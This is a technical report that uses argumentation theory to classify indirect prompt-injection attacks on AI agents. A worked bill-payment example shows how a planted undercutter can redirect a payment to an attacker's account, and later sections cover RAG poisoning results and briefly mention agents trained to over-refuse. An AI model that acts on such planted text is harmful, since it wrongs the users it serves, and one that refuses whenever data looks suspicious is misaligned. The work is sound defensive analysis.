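# Classifying attacks on AI agents' reasoning by how they defeat an inference

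## Agents, reasoning traces and three ways to defeat an inference

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading outside material, writing out its reasoning, and calling tools such as a web browser, an email program or a code interpreter. Much of the outside material comes from people who have no authority over the task, and any of them can plant text that changes what the agent concludes or does. For example, a planted remark or request may lead an agent to pass a faulty program as safe or forward a private file to a stranger. Argumentation theory, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, distinguishes three ways one piece of reasoning can defeat another: it can deny a premise, give a reason for the opposite conclusion, or cast doubt on the link between the premises and the conclusion.

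### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program around the model puts the user's request into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it writes the final message.

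Each output is added to the prompt, so a web page the agent opened at the third step is normally still there at the thirtieth. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far. This list could in principle keep a conclusion the agent drew from a bad source but omit the source itself.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the same loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent works from a context

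$$H_t = (s,\ t_u,\ a_{1:t-1},\ o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), $t_u$ is the user's task, and $a$ and $o$ are the earlier actions and observations, an observation being whatever a tool returned. Each action is a pair, $a_t = (\rho_t, c_t)$. Here $\rho_t$ is text, either reasoning or a reply, and $c_t$ is the set of tool calls. The agent can trust the system prompt and the user's task. It cannot extend that trust to the observations, which He and colleagues call the data channel. If an attacker alters the observation at step $t$, every later context contains the alteration.

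The reasoning trace is the written record of the steps between what an agent read and what it concluded or did. In the notation above, it consists mainly of the texts $\rho$. If a company asks an agent to pay a supplier once a shipment has arrived, the trace might record that the carrier's tracking page shows "delivered", that the shipment has therefore arrived, and that the invoice is therefore due. Outsiders cannot always read the whole trace. Codex keeps a stretch of reasoning as a short plain summary and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so an auditor outside OpenAI would have little more than the summary.

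### Where outsiders' text enters

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists web pages, documents, emails, retrieved records and tool responses as the usual channels. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) adds the comments that anyone can leave on a public bug report. For an agent that drives a browser, Anthropic counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible way in. Agents with a persistent memory also read back stored records, some of which may have come from outside. When several agents work together, each reads what the others write. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts the reasoning of such peers among an agent's inputs, along with retrieved documents and tool outputs.

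The people behind these channels have authority only over their own content. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that a web page's author may decide what the page contains, and a tool provider may decide what data the tool returns, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. Models often fail to maintain this distinction, partly because of how they process text. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), trusted instructions and outside data reach the model as one sequence of tokens (small units of text) and pass through the same layers, with no hard boundary between them. OpenAI's interface attaches a role to each item in the prompt and ranks the roles from system and developer down to user and assistant, but a model has to learn to follow this ranking and may fail to.

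An indirect prompt injection arrives by one of these routes, in content that the agent reads while working. It differs from a direct injection, in which the attacker types into the conversation, and from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model needs only to refuse. Refusal is a poor answer to an indirect injection, as He and colleagues point out, because the user's task is legitimate and the planted text sits among data that the agent needs. Refusing would stop the attack but leave the task unfinished.

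Many writers use "prompt injection" only for planted instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, describes a third party who misleads the model by injecting malicious instructions into the conversation. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* treats instruction injection as the most representative case of a broader category, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for some other component of its context. The broader meaning is more useful here because a text can change a conclusion without giving an order, and even texts that do give orders tend to include reasons. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which works by persuading people. In one attack from 2025, the attacker sent an email that presented the request as routine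 office business and claimed that the assistant already had the necessary authorisation. The attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request.

He and colleagues describe a similar device, in which the injected text claims that the user's task is already complete. This can easily be read as an argument, though they do not analyse it as one. An agent that accepts the claim can reason from this false premise to the attacker's task.

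### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of eligible cases in which it achieves its aim. Studies differ in which cases they count as eligible and what they count as the aim. He and colleagues report the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Hu and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack, and in their main tests an attack succeeds if any of up to ten candidate sentences, each tried separately, produces a wrong answer. These differences make the two studies' rates almost impossible to compare.

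The number of attempts and the setting matter as much. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

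Later models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), though attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often.

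These numbers measure whether the agent carried out a planted task. They miss wrong conclusions that the agent reached with no task involved, so they don't show how firmly a model holds on to a sound inference. Hu and colleagues overturned nearly half of the medical answers that GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family as Sol, had first got right, using sentences that contained no instructions. Their ten tries and choice of denominator explain part of the difference between their result and these numbers, but they also measured a different failure.

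Counts can also be misleading because an injection can be present without succeeding, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses. A detector trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones may react to the wording of an attack even when the attack fails.

### Inferences that new information can undo

Almost everything an agent concludes from its reading is open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but could be true while the conclusion is false. For example, a "delivered" entry on a tracking page is a good reason to think that the shipment has arrived, but parcels are sometimes marked as delivered when they have not arrived.

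If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when more premises are added, whereas a single new sentence may force a reasoner to withdraw a defeasible conclusion. An attacker who can only add text, and cannot change the original evidence, may therefore still be able to remove a defeasible conclusion.

The modern study of defeasible reasoning began in law. In 1949 H. L. A. Hart observed that special circumstances can defeat the claim that a contract exists even when the case meets the standard definition of a contract. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to perception, and John Pollock, an American philosopher who later turned to artificial intelligence, developed it into a systematic theory from 1970 onwards. Pollock considered defeasible reasoning more than a second-rate substitute for deduction. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on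 the computational study of argument*, quote his view that "All interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps."

In his favourite example, an object looks red to you, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that it is lit by red light, which can make things look red when they are not. You should no longer infer that the object is red, but you have not learned that it is some other colour, since, as Pollock (2001) remarks in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, "red objects look red in red light too." If a friend who saw the object in daylight tells you instead that it is white, that is a reason to think you were wrong about the colour, but it has no bearing on how far looks can be trusted in general.

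Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, gives the definitions. Let P be a prima facie reason for Q, meaning a reason that creates a presumption in favour of Q which other information can defeat. Then:

- R is a rebutting defeater if R is a reason for denying Q.
- R is an undercutting defeater if R is a reason for doubting that P would not be true unless Q were true.

Someone who infers that an object is red because it looks red assumes that it would not look red if it were not red. The double negative in the second definition expresses this assumption. The red light is a reason to doubt that assumption, and Pollock abbreviates this doubt as P ⊗ Q, which one can read as "P does not guarantee Q".

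Other logicians proposed a separate kind of defeater for cases where one argument uses more specific information than a competing argument. For example, most birds fly, so a bird called Tweety probably flies. But Tweety is a penguin, and most penguins do not fly. Pollock replied that the fact about penguins undercuts the inference from birds in general, and held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters are the only kinds.

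The two kinds leave a reasoner in different positions. Suppose that Smith says it is raining, Jones says it is not, and you consider them equally reliable. Pollock says you should withhold belief, since you have equally good reasons on both sides. If, instead of hearing from Jones, you had learned that Smith was talking about another city, you would have no reason on either side, and any new evidence about the weather would settle the matter because nothing would count against it.

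### The warrant, and the attack on a premise

An undercutter calls into doubt what the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin had earlier called the warrant, in his analysis of everyday arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on his model, explain its parts as replies to a persistent challenger. You make a claim. The challenger asks what you have to go on, and you cite facts, which Toulmin called data and many later writers call grounds. The challenger accepts the facts and asks how you get from them to the claim. You answer with the warrant, a statement that facts of this sort entitle one to draw conclusions of that sort. If the challenger doubts the warrant too, you give its backing, which may be a statute, statistics or a system of classification, depending on the field.

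In the shipment case, the claim is that the goods have arrived, and the grounds are the entry on the tracking page. The warrant is that a carrier's "delivered" normally means the goods have reached the address. People seldom state their warrants, and a reasoning trace may well omit them too. Toulmin thought of the warrant as a licence to infer rather than an unstated premise. The distinction matters because anyone who writes the warrant in as a premise turns a challenge to the link between grounds and claim into a challenge to a premise.

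Toulmin and Pollock use "rebut" differently. Toulmin's "rebuttal" covers circumstances in which one would have to set aside the authority of the warrant, which is much closer to Pollock's undercutting defeater than to his rebutting defeater. From here on, "rebutting" has Pollock's sense.

The simplest objection to an argument is that its facts are wrong, and neither of Pollock's two kinds covers it. Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, added it as a third kind, called premise attack or undermining, following earlier work by Gerard Vreeswijk. Until then, logicians had mostly placed all of an argument's uncertainty either in its premises or in its inference steps. Prakken wanted a framework that allowed uncertainty in both. An agent on the open web has to allow for both, since a page it reads may be false, and a true page may still be a poor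 guide to the question. Pollock could manage without the third kind because a doubtful premise is often the conclusion of an earlier inference, which can itself be rebutted or undercut.

Applied to the shipment, the three kinds look like this.

| Kind | What the agent learns | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Premise attack (undermining) | The "delivered" entry belongs to a different order | No evidence about this shipment |
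| Rebutting attack | The warehouse log shows that nothing arrived that day | Evidence on both sides |
| Undercutting attack | This carrier marks parcels "delivered" when the van leaves the depot | A true entry that does not settle where the goods are |

In all three cases the agent should hold the payment for now, so someone who saw only the outcome could not tell the cases apart. But the next step differs: the agent should look up the right order in the first case, compare the reliability of the carrier and the warehouse in the second, and find other evidence of arrival in the third.

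### Two meanings of "attack"

Security researchers and argumentation theorists use the word "attack" differently. In security, an attack is an act by an adversary, who plants content to change what an agent concludes or does. In argumentation theory, it is a relation between two arguments, and it holds whether or not anyone means harm. If a colleague politely points out that the tracking entry belongs to another order, the colleague's argument stands in this relation to the agent's. From here on, "attack" alone means the adversary's act, and "attack relation" means the relation between arguments. The three kinds keep their usual names.

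The two do not match one to one. An adversary's paragraph may contain several arguments, each aimed at a different step in the agent's reasoning, or none, if it only issues an order and the agent obeys. An attack relation also does not always end in defeat. Prakken reserves "defeat" for attack relations that succeed after the arguments are compared for strength or trustworthiness, which requires formal rules for deciding which arguments stand.

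### Justified defeat and effective attack

Pollock's theory concerns what a reasoner ought to believe. Prakken and Horty describe his aim as an account of how arguments and their defeat relations determine "what a cognizer should believe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents his rules as normative, but records Wolfgang Spohn's complaint that they are based on nothing firmer than intuitions about cases. An adversary only needs the model to give up the inference, whether or not it should.

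Defeat is justified when a careful reasoner with the same information should accept it. An attack is effective when it makes the model abandon an inference, whether or not it should. Hu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they write that a reliable agent has to judge both whether a statement is true and whether it warrants changing a conclusion. Their code-review example shows an effective attack that produced an unjustified defeat. The assistant had correctly found that a program was vulnerable, but it withdrew that finding, with a stated confidence of 0.98, after a note stated that one operation in the program stayed within its memory bounds. The note was correct but irrelevant, because the vulnerability was of another type.

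The opposite failure gets less attention. An agent that dismisses a true warning about the carrier's habits will pay for goods that are still on a van. Defences can make this failure more likely. He et al. warn that agents trained with a single score for the whole run can learn to abort or refuse whenever outside data looks suspicious. A developer who measures only how often added text changes the agent's conclusion would rate such an agent as robust, even though it has just stopped using the information it reads.

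Justified defeat can also rest on a falsehood. Suppose the attacker has broken into the warehouse's log and deleted the record of the shipment. The agent has good reason to trust the log, and a careful clerk with the same two documents would also hold the payment. The attack is effective and the defeat is justified, so better reasoning from those documents would not have prevented the error. A more secure log or an independent source would help. OpenAI similarly concludes that when a filter screens incoming text, detecting a well-built attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

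What an attacker gains by defeating an inference depends on how the agent acts when in doubt. Pollock separates reasoning about what to believe from reasoning about what to do. Someone with equally good reasons for choosing either of two picnic sites may as well pick at random, but someone with equally good evidence for two diseases should wait if the wrong treatment is dangerous. An attacker who wants to stop a payment may therefore need only to create doubt. One who wants a payment made usually has to give the agent a positive belief, which undercutting alone rarely does.

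Existing classifications mostly ignore these differences. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a scheme that sorts attacks on agents by target, such as perception, reasoning, memory or the human who reads the output. One of its six classes, semantic manipulation, covers any content that distorts the agent's conclusions through an emotional or authoritative tone. Argumentation theory would divide that class into three categories, according to what happens to the inference. Can these categories sort the attacks that researchers have demonstrated, or do too many attacks fit several categories or none? If they can, does the sorting help anyone stop an attack, for instance by showing a monitor which step of a reasoning trace to check and what to check it against?

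## An agent's task written as an argument graph

Suppose a user tells an agent "pay my electricity bill". The agent finds a bill in the mailbox, checks who sent it, concludes that it is genuine and that the money is due, and pays. If we write this reasoning out as arguments, we can compute how each kind of planted text affects it. The notation comes from ASPIC+. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken stress that it is a framework for specifying systems rather than a system, because its users choose the language, the rules and the ranking of arguments. We make those choices for this example below, and some of them change the result.

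### Premises, rules and arguments

An ASPIC+ model has a knowledge base of statements that arguments may start from. Some are axioms, which nothing can attack. The others are ordinary premises, which are uncertain and open to attack. Inference rules lead from these statements to further ones. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions hold. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion.

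For the bill, the knowledge base has one axiom and two ordinary premises:

- $u$ (axiom): the user has asked the agent to pay the electricity bill.
- $e_1$: a bill for 84 euros, payable to account A, is in the mailbox.
- $e_2$: the bill's sender address matches the one in the supply contract.

Three defeasible rules lead from there to the payment:

- $r_1$: $e_1, e_2 \Rightarrow g$, where $g$ means that the bill is genuine.
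- $r_2$: $g \Rightarrow d$, where $d$ means that 84 euros is due to account A.
- $r_3$: $d, u \Rightarrow p$, where $p$ means that the agent should pay 84 euros to account A.

The request is an axiom because the agent can trust the user's task. None of the rules is strict, since a forger can imitate an address, and the user may already have paid a genuine bill.

Rules are not statements in the model's language, so a rule cannot be negated directly. ASPIC+ therefore uses a naming function $n$ to give a defeasible rule a name in the language. The name stands for the statement that the rule applies in the case at hand. If $r_1$ is also the name of the first rule, then $\neg r_1$ means that, in this case, the bill and the matching address do not support the conclusion that the bill is genuine. A named rule is much like Toulmin's warrant in that it is separate from the premises but a challenger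 can still question it.

Arguments grow step by step. Every statement in the knowledge base is an argument for itself, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a new one. The bill gives six:

$$E_1\!: e_1 \qquad E_2\!: e_2 \qquad U\!: u$$
$$G\!: E_1, E_2 \Rightarrow g \qquad D\!: G \Rightarrow d \qquad P\!: D, U \Rightarrow p$$

Each argument contains the arguments it is built from as subarguments. $P$ contains all the others, so anything that defeats $G$ also defeats $D$ and $P$.

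### From attack relations to defeat

Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the current definitions. Write $-\varphi$ for the opposite of a statement $\varphi$. An argument $X$ stands in an attack relation to an argument $Y$ in one of three cases:

- $X$ undermines $Y$ if the conclusion of $X$ is $-\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is an ordinary premise of $Y$.
- $X$ rebuts $Y$ if the conclusion of $X$ is $-\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the conclusion of a defeasible step in $Y$.
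- $X$ undercuts $Y$ if the conclusion of $X$ is $-n(r)$, where $r$ is a defeasible rule that $Y$ applies.

$X$ can attack only through its final conclusion. If an argument reaches $-\varphi$ as an intermediate step, the attacker is its subargument for $-\varphi$. The definitions also don't allow attacks on strict steps. The conditions of a strict step guarantee its conclusion, so someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or an earlier defeasible step.

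Whether an attack defeats its target can depend on a preference ordering, where $X \prec Y$ means that $Y$ ranks strictly above $X$. If $X$ undermines or rebuts $Y$, it defeats $Y$ unless $X$ ranks strictly below the part of $Y$ that it contradicts. If $X$ undercuts $Y$, it defeats $Y$ regardless of the ordering.

### Dung's graph and the grounded extension

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed that one can decide which arguments stand without looking inside them. His method needs only a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ whenever $X$ defeats $Y$. For any set $S$ of arguments, let

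$$F(S) = \{X : \text{for every } Y \text{ that defeats } X, \text{ some member of } S \text{ defeats } Y\}.$$

$F(S)$ is thus the set of arguments that $S$ can defend. The grounded extension is the smallest set that $F$ leaves unchanged. To compute it for a finite graph, start with the empty set and apply $F$ repeatedly until a round adds nothing. The first round, $F^1$, adds the arguments that nothing defeats. The second, $F^2$, adds the arguments whose defeaters are all defeated by members of $F^1$. Software can carry out these steps, and *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses such software to score language models' answers.

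An argument that enters after the first round is reinstated. For example, suppose $Y$ defeats $X$, $Z$ defeats $Y$, and nothing defeats $Z$. Then $Z$ enters in the first round and $X$ enters in the second.

Every argument has one of three statuses. It is justified if it belongs to the grounded extension, overruled if a justified argument defeats it, and defensible otherwise, meaning the dispute is undecided. Before anyone plants anything, the bill's six arguments have no defeaters, so all six enter the grounded extension in the first round and the payment is justified. We assume the agent pays only if the payment is justified.

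### Three planted texts, with no preferences

An attacker controls a web page that the agent opens while looking up the electricity supplier. Each of three versions of the page adds one ordinary premise to the knowledge base. For now, no argument ranks above any other.

The page contains **a denial of $e_2$**, the claim that the contract lists a different address. This gives the argument $M\!: \neg e_2$, which undermines $E_2$, $G$, $D$ and $P$, since all of them use the premise $e_2$. $E_2$ undermines $M$ in turn, because their conclusions are opposites and $M$ is only an ordinary premise. $G$, $D$ and $P$ do not attack $M$, because their final conclusions are about other things. The first round admits $E_1$ and $U$. Neither defeats anything, so the second round adds nothing. $M$, $E_2$, $G$, $D$ and $P$ are all defensible, and the agent withholds the payment.

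**A reason for $\neg d$.** According to the page, the supplier received 84 euros from this customer last week. Call this premise $s$, and suppose the agent applies the rule $r_4$: $s \Rightarrow \neg d$, because a bill the customer has already paid is no longer due. The arguments are $S\!: s$ and $N\!: S \Rightarrow \neg d$. $N$ and $D$ rebut each other, and $N$ also rebuts $P$ through $D$. The first round admits $E_1$, $E_2$, $U$, $G$ and $S$, and then the process stops. The agent accepts that the bill is genuine but can't decide whether the money is due, so $D$, $N$ and $P$ are defensible.

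**A challenge to $r_1$.** According to the page, the supplier gave up its old email address last month. Let $w$ be this claim, and let $r_5$ be the rule $w \Rightarrow \neg r_1$, since an abandoned address is no longer evidence that a bill is genuine. The arguments are $W\!: w$ and $C\!: W \Rightarrow \neg r_1$. $C$ undercuts $G$, and with it $D$ and $P$. Only an argument for $\neg w$, $r_1$ or $\neg r_5$ could attack $C$, and the agent has none. The first round admits $E_1$, $E_2$, $U$, $W$ and $C$, and the process again stops. $C$ is justified, so $G$, $D$ and $P$ are overruled.

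The three outcomes are equally good for someone who only wants the bill to go unpaid, but they differ in how firmly they rule out payment. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict and can defend themselves. The denial of $e_2$ produces two preferred extensions, one with $M$ and the other with the payment, and an agent willing to act on either could still pay. Prakken thinks such boldness can suit a software agent that has to choose between conflicting goals, but not a judge deciding on guilt. Caution seems the better policy for a payment. The undercutter leaves no such choice because its graph has no cycles, and Dung proved that a finite graph without cycles has only one preferred extension, which is also the grounded extension.

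In each case the attacker supplied only a premise. The premise denying $e_2$ was itself the counterargument, while the other two texts also relied on rules that the agent already accepted, $r_4$ and $r_5$. ASPIC+ keeps rules and premises separate, but a language model has no fixed list of rules, so an attacker can try to use planted text to make it accept a new rule as well as a new fact. The computation shows only which defeats are justified. Finding out which attacks are effective requires experiments.

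### Adding a trust ordering

An obvious defence is to trust the web page less than the mailbox and the contract. Let $X \prec Y$ whenever $X$ uses at least one premise from the page and $Y$ uses none. ASPIC+ allows any ordering of arguments, including this one.

$M$ now ranks below $E_2$, so its undermining attack fails. It fails against $P$ too, because the definition compares $M$ with $e_2$, the point of conflict. $E_2$ still defeats $M$, so all six original arguments enter in the first round, $M$ is overruled, and the agent pays. $N$ also ranks below $D$, so $D$ defeats $N$, $N$ does not defeat $D$, and the agent pays in this case too. $C$ ranks below $G$, but undercutting leads to defeat whatever the ordering, so the computation is the same as before.

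| Planted text | Attack relation | Payment, no preferences | Payment, trust ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract lists another address | Undermines $e_2$ | Defensible, withheld | Justified, made |
| The supplier already received 84 euros | Rebuts $d$ | Defensible, withheld | Justified, made |
| The supplier gave up the address | Undercuts $r_1$ | Overruled, withheld | Overruled, withheld |

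The rebuttal fails only because this ordering ranks whole arguments. Developers might prefer to rank individual premises and derive the ordering of arguments from them, and Prakken describes two standard ways of doing so. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in the two arguments, and compares their premises only if neither argument has such a rule. It places $N$ below $D$ only if $r_4$ ranks below $r_2$, which a ranking of premises does not establish. For arguments like these, the weakest-link principle ranks one argument below another only if it has both worse premises and worse rules. Under either principle, if the developer ranks only the premises, $N$ and $D$ still defeat each other and the payment stays undecided.

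The last-link principle can give a worse result when the page states $\neg d$ outright and the agent stores it as a premise. The assertion involves no defeasible rule, while $D$ does, so the assertion ranks above $D$ even if the page is the least trusted source. The payment is then overruled. A developer can avoid this by storing "the page states that nothing is due" as the premise and adding a low-ranked rule that leads from the statement to its truth.

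The ordering also does not protect assumptions made for lack of evidence. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018), evidence against such an assumption defeats it regardless of preferences, because the assumption was reasonable only while no such evidence existed. If the agent had assumed the bill was unpaid because it found no record of a payment, the page's report of a payment would have defeated that assumption however low the page ranked.

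Finally, the agent has to know where each statement came from, and it may not be able to tell from the channel alone. If the attacker sends an email instead of publishing a page, the planted text arrives in the same mailbox as the bill. "Mailbox data" then deserves trust only if it means what the mail system itself records, such as a message's existence and its verified sender, and not what the message asserts.

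Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tried a trust ordering of this kind in fact-checking. In their method, a model labels pairs of retrieved items as supporting, contradicting or neither. When two items contradict each other, an arrow runs from the more credible one to the less credible one. A language model then answers using the grounded extension. When they used the extension to filter the evidence, the method was more accurate than ordinary retrieval-based answering in all six settings, though the unfiltered version was more accurate still on one of the three datasets. They did not test resistance to planted text.

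Two features of the method would matter under attack. First, it draws no arrow between equally credible items, so it can accept both sides of a contradiction, whereas in ASPIC+ two equal rebutting arguments would block each other. Second, it has no undercutters. The remark about the abandoned address contradicts neither the bill nor the matching address, so a search for contradictions would probably miss it, and the final model would receive it as accepted evidence.

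### Why undercutting ignores preferences

Modgil and Prakken exempt undercutters because preferences settle conflicts between reasons for and against the same conclusion, such as $D$ and $N$, and an undercutter offers no rival conclusion. An undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, and they argue that making its success depend on a ranking of the two arguments would contradict that preference.

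This is convincing for a reasoner who has accepted the undercutter's premises. If the supplier has given up the address, it would be odd to keep treating the address as proof of origin just because the news came from an obscure page. The weak point in the example comes earlier, when the agent accepts $w$. A preference ordering only resolves conflicts between arguments, and nothing attacks $w$, so $w$ enters the grounded extension in the first round however low it ranks.

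Pollock took the other view in his later work. In Prakken and Horty's formulation of his rule, every defeater, including an undercutter, must be at least as strong as the step it targets. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or inference. Suppose, for illustration, that the page has strength 0.3 and everything in $G$ has at least 0.8. Then $C$ has strength 0.3 at most and cannot defeat $G$. Pollock meant strength as a degree of justified belief, but a trust score could take its place. The planted undercutter would then fail like the other two texts. But the agent would be paying a bill because it came from an address it still believed the supplier had abandoned.

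### Defeating the undercutter

One remedy within standard ASPIC+ is to dispute the undercutter's premise. Suppose the agent looks up the supplier's current details in the contract records and finds that the address is still in use. This gives a new argument, $V\!: \neg w$, which undermines both $W$ and $C$. $W$ also undermines $V$, but this attack fails because $W$ comes from the page and ranks lower. The first round admits $E_1$, $E_2$, $U$ and $V$. In the second, $G$, $D$ and $P$ are reinstated because $V$ defeats $C$, their only defeater, so the payment is justified again.

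Both the new evidence and the trust ordering are necessary. Without the ordering, $V$ and $W$ defeat each other, and neither enters the grounded extension. $C$ is then defensible but no longer justified. It would still block the payment, because a defensible argument can prevent other arguments from being justified. Prakken calls such arguments "zombie arguments".

The agent could also argue that $r_1$ does apply, perhaps because the bill quotes a meter reading that an outsider would not know. This argument rebuts $C$, and Modgil and Prakken note that preferences count when an undercutter's conclusion is disputed. But the new argument uses its own defeasible rule, which a second planted remark could undercut. $V$ contains no defeasible rule, so an adversary can only undermine it, and the trust ordering protects it against that attack.

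When the agent has no evidence about the address, it can instead restrict who may submit undercutters. The crudest way is to leave $r_1$ unnamed, which ASPIC+ permits so that a designer can protect some defeasible steps from attack. But then nobody could undercut $r_1$, not even the supplier with a genuine warning that criminals had taken over its email.

A more selective restriction uses undercutting. In *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken describe a witness, Jan, who claims to have met John in Amsterdam on a morning when someone else saw John in a London park. Jan has a reason to lie, since John is his friend and a robbery suspect. This undercuts the inference from Jan's statement to its truth, so the London sighting stands. The agent can treat the page similarly. It can take as an axiom, $o$, that the text came from neither the supplier nor the bank, and add the strict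 rule $o \rightarrow \neg r_5$. The resulting argument undercuts $C$. Nothing can attack this argument, because its premise is an axiom and its only step is strict. $G$, $D$ and $P$ return in the second round.

The axiom has to come from the agent's own log of where it read each text. If the agent trusted the author named on the page, an attacker could claim to be the supplier.

Any restriction by source will sometimes suppress a true warning. If a news site reports that fraudsters are sending bills from the supplier's address, a careful clerk would stop and check, but an agent with the rule above would pay. A compromise is to let an outsider's undercutter trigger a search for evidence about $w$ and hold the payment until the search finds something like $V$. Outsiders could then delay payments, but their text alone would no longer settle whether the agent pays.

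### Stopping a payment and redirecting it

None of the three planted texts gets the agent to send money to the attacker. The arguments they create end in $\neg e_2$, $s$, $\neg d$, $w$ or $\neg r_1$, and none of these statements mentions another account. Defeat only removes conclusions, so to get the agent to pay someone else, the attacker has to add an argument that ends in that payment.

Suppose the page now contains the claim $z$ that the supplier takes payments at account Z. Account Z belongs to the attacker. Two rules that an ordinary clerk might follow lead from this claim to a payment. The first, $g, z \Rightarrow d_Z$, leads from a genuine bill and a change of account to the conclusion that 84 euros are due to account Z. The second, $d_Z, u \Rightarrow p_Z$, leads from that conclusion to the payment. We call the resulting arguments $D_Z$ and $P_Z$. Since the same 84 euros cannot be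 due to both accounts, we add the strict rules $d \rightarrow \neg d_Z$ and $d_Z \rightarrow \neg d$.

This attempt fails under the trust ordering. Extending $D$ by the first strict rule gives an argument for $\neg d_Z$, which defeats $D_Z$ and $P_Z$. The corresponding argument against $D$ contains a premise from the page, so it ranks lower and does not defeat $D$. The agent therefore pays account A. Without the ordering, the two sides would block each other and the agent would pay nobody.

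Now suppose the agent also draws the natural conclusion that, after a change of account, a genuine bill naming account A no longer shows that money is due there. This rule, $z \Rightarrow \neg r_2$, gives an undercutter, $K$, which nothing attacks. The first round admits $E_1$, $E_2$, $U$, $G$, $K$ and the bare statement $z$. $K$ defeats $D$, and with it the argument for $\neg d_Z$, which was all that kept out $D_Z$ and $P_Z$. Both are reinstated in the second round, so the payment to account Z is justified, as the attacker wanted, and the payment to account A is overruled. The trust ordering still applies, but the undercutter has removed the trusted argument that would have won the comparison.

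An attacker who wants the money must leave the bill genuine and change only where the money goes. The redirected payment depends on $G$ as much as the honest one does, and the earlier undercutter, which challenged $r_1$, would have defeated $G$.

A contract record naming account A as the supplier's current account would reverse the result. The record would give the agent a trusted premise $\neg z$, which defeats $K$, $D_Z$ and $P_Z$ because all three use $z$. The argument for paying account A would then be reinstated in the second round.

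## Attacks on premises

In the electricity-bill example, planted text that denied a premise could stop the payment but could not send the money elsewhere. To get a particular wrong result, an attacker has to give the agent a false premise, which arrives in a retrieved document, a stored memory or a tool's output. The agent applies a rule to the premise and bases its next step on the result, so the answer will be wrong even if the rule and every later inference are valid.

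### Denying a premise and replacing one

Suppose an attacker uses a web page to claim that the amount on the bill, 84 euros, is wrong. The agent may hold the payment, but it has no reason to pay a different amount. If the attacker instead alters the output of the tool that reads the mailbox, so that the amount on the bill appears as 184 euros, the agent follows the same rules as before and pays 184 euros.

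When a page denies a premise, it creates an attack relation between its claim and that premise. A replaced figure conflicts with the true one only if the agent has both. If the tool returned only the altered bill, the tampering creates no attack relation. The agent's graph then contains no argument against the payment, so the false conclusion enters the grounded extension in the first round.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a similar category called condition injection, in which planted text makes the agent treat an invented condition as true and take the wrong branch of a task. None of the researchers below sort their experiments by the categories of argumentation theory, so placing an experiment under premise attacks is this report's interpretation.

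### Poisoned document collections

Many agents answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component picks the stored texts most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can add a few texts to the collection but cannot see the rest of it. Each planted text has to get the search component to select it for the target question and get a model that reads it to give the attacker's chosen answer.

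They took 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. It had answered 70% to 83% correctly before the attack, so these rates include some questions it would have got wrong anyway.

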